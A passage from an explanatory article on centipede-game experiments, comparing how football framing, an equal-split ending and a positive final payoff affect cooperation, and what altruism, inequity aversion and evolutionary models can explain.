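| Ordinary | 111 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Joint prize | 121 | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Football | 91 | 1.95 | 1.81 |

Students also expected more passing in the joint-prize and football versions, which would give even a selfish player more reason to pass. But most of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for these expectations. Passing at the last move is stronger evidence of concern for others, because the player can't be hoping for a pass in return. Second movers in the football version passed 1.81 times on average. All of them passed at move 2, so 81% must also have passed at the last move. In the ordinary version, at most 45% did.

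Risk aversion might explain some of the difference between the ordinary and joint-prize versions. At the last move of the joint-prize version, the second mover could take, for a 40% chance of €160, or pass, for an 80% chance of €40. Taking is worth twice as much on average, but a selfish person who is very risk-averse might still pass. Neither risk aversion nor fixed preferences over payoffs can explain the further increase in cooperation in the football version, where the odds and prizes were the same as in the joint-prize version.

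Team reasoning can explain the increase, but so can other effects of the football story. Players may have followed the habit of passing to a teammate in a better position, or cared more about someone described as a teammate. Agreement that individuals should put the community first didn't predict passing, so the story seems to have mattered more than people's general attitudes. Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues also found high cooperation with the football version in Bavarian beer gardens during the 2014 World Cup, though football fans at a match screening may be especially inclined to pass.

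The contrast with the Konstanz experiment suggests that having a common goal may matter more than merely being in the same group. In Konstanz, students who liked the same painter belonged to the same group, but the centipede game gave them no common goal.

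## Does the prospect of an equal split keep players in the game?

Unlike the football story, which changed the wording, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues gave players a common goal by changing only the last payoff. In their 2026 study, 326 people played a six-move centipede game online in which the total started at 40 points and grew by 40 after each pass. A player who took got three-quarters of the total. If nobody took, both players got nothing in one version of the game, played by 164 participants, and split the total equally in the other, played by 162.

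Each participant was randomly assigned to one ending. Participants played two rounds in the same role, with a new partner in the second. One round counted for payment, at a penny a point. The table gives the payoffs and the estimated share of games that ended at each point, averaged over both rounds.

| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets | Games with the zero ending | Games with the equal split |
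|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at move 1 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 22% |
| Second mover takes at move 2 | 20 | 60 | 26% | 19% |
| First mover takes at move 3 | 90 | 30 | 26% | 11% |
| Second mover takes at move 4 | 40 | 120 | 16% | 10% |
| First mover takes at move 5 | 150 | 50 | 7% | 10% |
| Second mover takes at move 6 | 60 | 180 | 4% | 3% |
| Both pass throughout | 0 or 140 | 0 or 140 | 1% | 25% |

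(The researchers' description of the payoffs fits a final total of either 240 or 280 points. The figures here assume 280, because with 240 the equilibrium they report wouldn't hold at their fitted values.)

With the zero ending, most games stopped at or near moves 2 and 3. With the equal split, stopping peaked at the start and at the very end, and the share of games that reached the end rose by 24 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 31). The equal split made almost no difference to how many first movers took immediately.

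That average combines two rounds with different results. With the equal split, 30% of games ended at the first move in round one and 15% in round two. The researchers think people who saw a partner pass became more hopeful about the next one. The overall difference between rounds wasn't significant (p = 0.17), but that estimate includes the zero-ending games, which changed little. Among people offered the equal split, 42% passed more often in round two and 20% passed less often. With the zero ending, 26% passed more often and 24% less often. Some of the increase may not reflect a change of plan, since a player whose partner takes early has fewer chances to pass.

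### The last two passes cost money

The best evidence of concern for others comes from the end of the game. At move 6, a second mover who passes gives up 40 points so that the first mover gets 80 more. A linear altruist passes if *w* is above 1/2, and an inequity-averse player passes if β is above 1/3. About 28% of the equal-split games reached move 6, and second movers passed in nearly nine out of ten of them. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, only a quarter of second movers passed at the last move.

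First movers also had to give up points to reach the equal split. At move 5 they could take 150 points, while the equal split would give them only 140. A selfish first mover should therefore take, whatever they expect the second mover to do. Yet about 73% of the first movers who reached move 5 passed.

Mistakes by selfish players can't explain this. In a quantal response model, a player chooses the worse of two options less than half the time. Passing is worse for a selfish player at both of these moves, so fewer than a quarter of the games that reach move 5 should go on to the equal split. In the experiment, about 65% did.

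The sacrifices were small, though. The second mover gave up 40p, or 20p in expectation, since only one of the two rounds counted. In games that reached these moves, both players had already passed at least twice, so gratitude may also have contributed. A quarter of games reached an equal split, but that doesn't mean that most people would pay for one.

Earlier passes are harder to interpret, because the equal split also gave selfish players a reason to continue. At move 4, a second mover could take 120 or pass and plan to take 180 at move 6. With the equal split, 73% of first movers would pass at move 5, so passing was worth about 145 on average. With the zero ending, only about 40% passed at move 5, so it was worth 102. A selfish second mover with accurate expectations would therefore continue at move 4 with the equal split and stop with the zero ending. Few people exploited their partners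 in this way, since only 3% of the equal-split games ended with a take at move 6.

### Orientation scores and trick questions

Before playing, participants completed the slider measure of social value orientation. Games tended to last longer when either player had a higher score. Each step up in the score (apparently one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of a later ending by about 1.25 for first movers (95% interval 1.02 to 1.54) and 1.33 for second movers (1.08 to 1.64). An odds ratio of 1.33 would raise the share of games going past a given move from 50% to 57%, for example. On average, games ended at move 2.92 when neither player was prosocial, 3.20 when one was, and 3.43 when both were.

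These effects are modest, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. As in other studies of orientation, prosocial people may have passed partly because they expected more passing from others. Everyone did the slider task first, which could have prompted them to think about sharing. But this wouldn't explain the difference between the two endings, because both groups did the tasks in the same order.

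After the game, participants took a version of the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind quickly. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The original test has three such questions. *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* cites an average of 1.24 correct answers among 3,428 people, 17% of whom got all three right.

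Scores on the test didn't significantly predict when games ended. If people passed because they failed to think the game through, reflective players should have stopped sooner. Among first movers, higher scores were instead associated with later endings (p = 0.09), and the estimate for second movers was close to zero (p = 0.89).

This is only weak evidence against limited reasoning. None of the questions requires backward induction, and a reflective selfish player would often have had good reason to pass early. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that the test also requires numerical ability, so a low score needn't mean that someone trusts their first thought. *Upon Repeated Reflection* adds that people who often take part in online studies may have seen the questions before. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues also recruited online, but they adapted their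 four questions from other sources, with one asking about cheese and crackers instead of a bat and a ball.

### Did the equal split make people more altruistic?

The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which successful ways of playing spread through a population. Each simulated player follows one of five plans, which set the chance of taking at each of the player's three turns. One plan is to toss a coin every time. The other four depend on a number *p* below 0.5, which represents noise:

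- **Constantly low.** The chance of taking is *p* at every turn.
- **Constantly high.** The chance is 1 − *p* at every turn.
- **Rising.** The chance goes from *p* to 0.5 to 1 − *p*.
- **Falling.** The chance goes from 1 − *p* to 0.5 to *p*.

Players value outcomes as linear altruists do, with δ as the weight *w*. Plans that do better than average by this measure become more common until the population stops changing. The researchers looked for the values of *p* and δ that made the predicted endings most closely match the real ones.

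| Ending | Noise, *p* | Concern for others, δ | Plan that takes over | Predicted share of games reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 0.1 | Rising | 1% |
| Equal split | 0.21 | 0.4 | Constantly low | 24% |

The model reproduces both patterns well. With the equal split, players pass 79% of the time at each of six moves, and 0.79⁶ is about 24%, very close to the 25% observed.

The equal split may not have made people more altruistic, even though δ is higher with that ending. Participants were assigned to the two endings at random, so the groups should have had similar preferences on average. The model can also account for the results without a difference in preferences, because its predictions depend on which plan takes over, and a wide range of δ leads to the same plan. With the zero ending and *p* at 0.25, the rising plan is the best reply to itself for any δ from almost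 zero to about 0.67. A δ of 0.4 would therefore fit the zero-ending data as well as 0.1 does.

With the equal split and *p* at 0.21, the constantly low plan is the best reply to itself when δ is above about 0.16. The rising plan is also the best reply to itself until δ reaches about 0.37. Between these two values, a population could settle on either plan, depending on where it started. Real people with the same moderate concern for others could keep passing or stop early, depending on what they expected of each other.

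The fitted δ also fails to explain the passes at the end. With a δ of 0.4, a second mover at move 6 values taking at 180 + 0.4 × 60 = 204 and the equal split at 140 + 0.4 × 140 = 196, and so should take. The simulated players usually pass anyway, because none of the five plans combines two likely passes with a likely take at the end. A real second mover whose dislike of being ahead, β, is above 1/3 would choose to pass. So δ may reflect this dislike, which the model leaves out. It may also reflect a belief that others will pass, or the pull of a focal point, an outcome so obvious that each player expects the other to aim for it.

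Other evolutionary models match behaviour in the doubling game without concern for others. In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), players start with a belief about when others will take, reason a limited number of steps from it and sometimes make errors. Plans spread only if they earn their users more, yet optimistic beliefs evolve and players take about halfway through the game. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar model to Kawagoe and Takizawa's data. The model's population can settle at 60% of players who reason one step ahead with a bias towards later, larger payoffs, and 40% who aim for their own highest payoff.

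A good fit from an evolutionary model doesn't show that people have the motives built into it. But selfish optimism doesn't explain the equal splits. The first mover's highest payoff is 150 at move 5 and the second mover's is 180 at move 6, so players seeking those amounts would take before reaching the split.

### A better ending without equality

The two endings differ in total payoff as well as fairness. The equal split gives the players 280 points in total and the other ending gives them nothing, which matters even to selfish players if they expect mistakes. Suppose a first mover at move 5 thinks the second mover has a 20% chance of passing by mistake. Passing is then worth 76 points with the equal split and 48 with the zero ending. Taking is worth 150 either way, so a first mover who passes by mistake loses fewer points with the equal split, and a quantal response model predicts that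 this mistake will happen more often. Second movers who expect this have more reason to pass at move 4.

Krockow, Pulford and Colman (2015) measured the effect of positive but unequal payoffs at the end of the game in *Competitive Centipede Games*. They had 82 psychology students at the University of Leicester play one of four eight-move games for 20 rounds with changing partners. In two of the games, the player who took got four times as much as the other, as in the usual doubling game. In the other two, the taker got everything. In one game of each kind, both players got nothing if neither took. The table shows the average move at which games ended (9 means nobody took).

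| | Positive ending | Zero ending |
|---|---|---|
| Taker gets four times as much | 6.13 | 4.29 |
| Taker gets everything | 5.74 | 5.12 |

In the ordinary doubling game with a positive ending, the first mover received 102.40 and the second mover 25.60 if both always passed. This split was as unequal as any other outcome, but games lasted 1.84 moves longer than with the zero ending. In Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, replacing the zero ending with an equal split lengthened games by only about one move on average. Longer games are therefore poor evidence that people want equality.

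The effect in Leicester is consistent with selfish play. At move 7 of the doubling game, a first mover can take 25.60 or pass and risk getting 12.80. With the positive ending, passing is worthwhile if the chance that the second mover passes at move 8 is above the usual threshold of 1 in 7. With the zero ending, passing is never worthwhile, because the first mover would get nothing if the second mover passed at move 8.

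But few players continued to the end, even when the ending was positive. Only 2.6% of the 820 games across all four versions got there, and games with a positive ending most often stopped at move 6. This makes the second peak in the equal-split games more informative than the later average. The comparison isn't exact, because the last pass cost the second mover half of what they could have taken in the Leicester doubling game but only 22% in the equal-split game.

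The effect of inequality was inconsistent. Giving the taker everything made games end sooner when the ending was positive but later when it was zero. Krockow, Pulford and Colman suggest that a final zero stands out less when the loser always gets zero, or that some players welcomed it as the only equal outcome. Two second movers did give up 51.20 at the last move, leaving both players with nothing. That choice requires a β above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1, so these may have been mistakes.

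The analysis also treated the 20 rounds of each game as independent observations, even though a single group of 18 to 22 students played all of them. The differences between games might therefore partly reflect how play happened to develop in each group. The gap of 1.84 moves is large enough that the ending probably mattered, but the smaller gaps are less reliable.

### The missing comparison

Researchers could separate the effect of equality from that of a positive ending by adding a third group in which the final total is also 280 but goes mostly to one player. The first mover could get 210 and the second mover 70, which would keep the 3-to-1 ratio of the rest of the game. If these games also lasted longer than games with a zero ending, equality couldn't be the reason they lasted longer.

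This comparison would work better for the early moves than for the last one. A second mover who passed at move 6 would now give up 110 points instead of 40, so fewer people would pass even if nobody cared about equality. A nearly equal split would keep the loss almost the same. The table shows what a second mover would need in order to pass at move 6 under several endings, assuming an α of 0.5 for the inequity-averse player.

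| Final payoffs (first mover, second mover) | Cost of the last pass | Altruism weight needed | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (140, 140) | 40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Nearly equal (145, 135) | 45 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Same total, unequal (210, 70) | 110 | 0.73 | 1.5, above Fehr and Schmidt's limit |
| Larger total, unequal (210, 140) | 40 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Altruism and inequity aversion both predict slightly less passing when the split is nearly equal than when it is exactly equal. A sharp drop would suggest that people value exact equality for its own sake or use it as a focal point. The two explanations make different predictions for the last row, where the second mover still gives up 40 points but the first mover gains more. Altruists should pass more often there than with the equal split, and inequity-averse players should pass less often.

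In *The relevance of equal splits in ultimatum games*, Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) replaced the equal offer in small ultimatum games with one that slightly favoured either the proposer or the responder, and proposers then made the fair offer less often. *The Relevance of Relative Position in Ultimatum Games* reports a later online replication attempt and a second experiment with 40 small games. The results didn't support the focal-point explanation, and people instead seemed to think a proposer needn't be generous if that would reverse who was ahead at the start. A centipede experiment should therefore include nearly equal splits in both directions, since a second mover who would accept 140 each, or 145 against 135, might refuse to finish even slightly behind.
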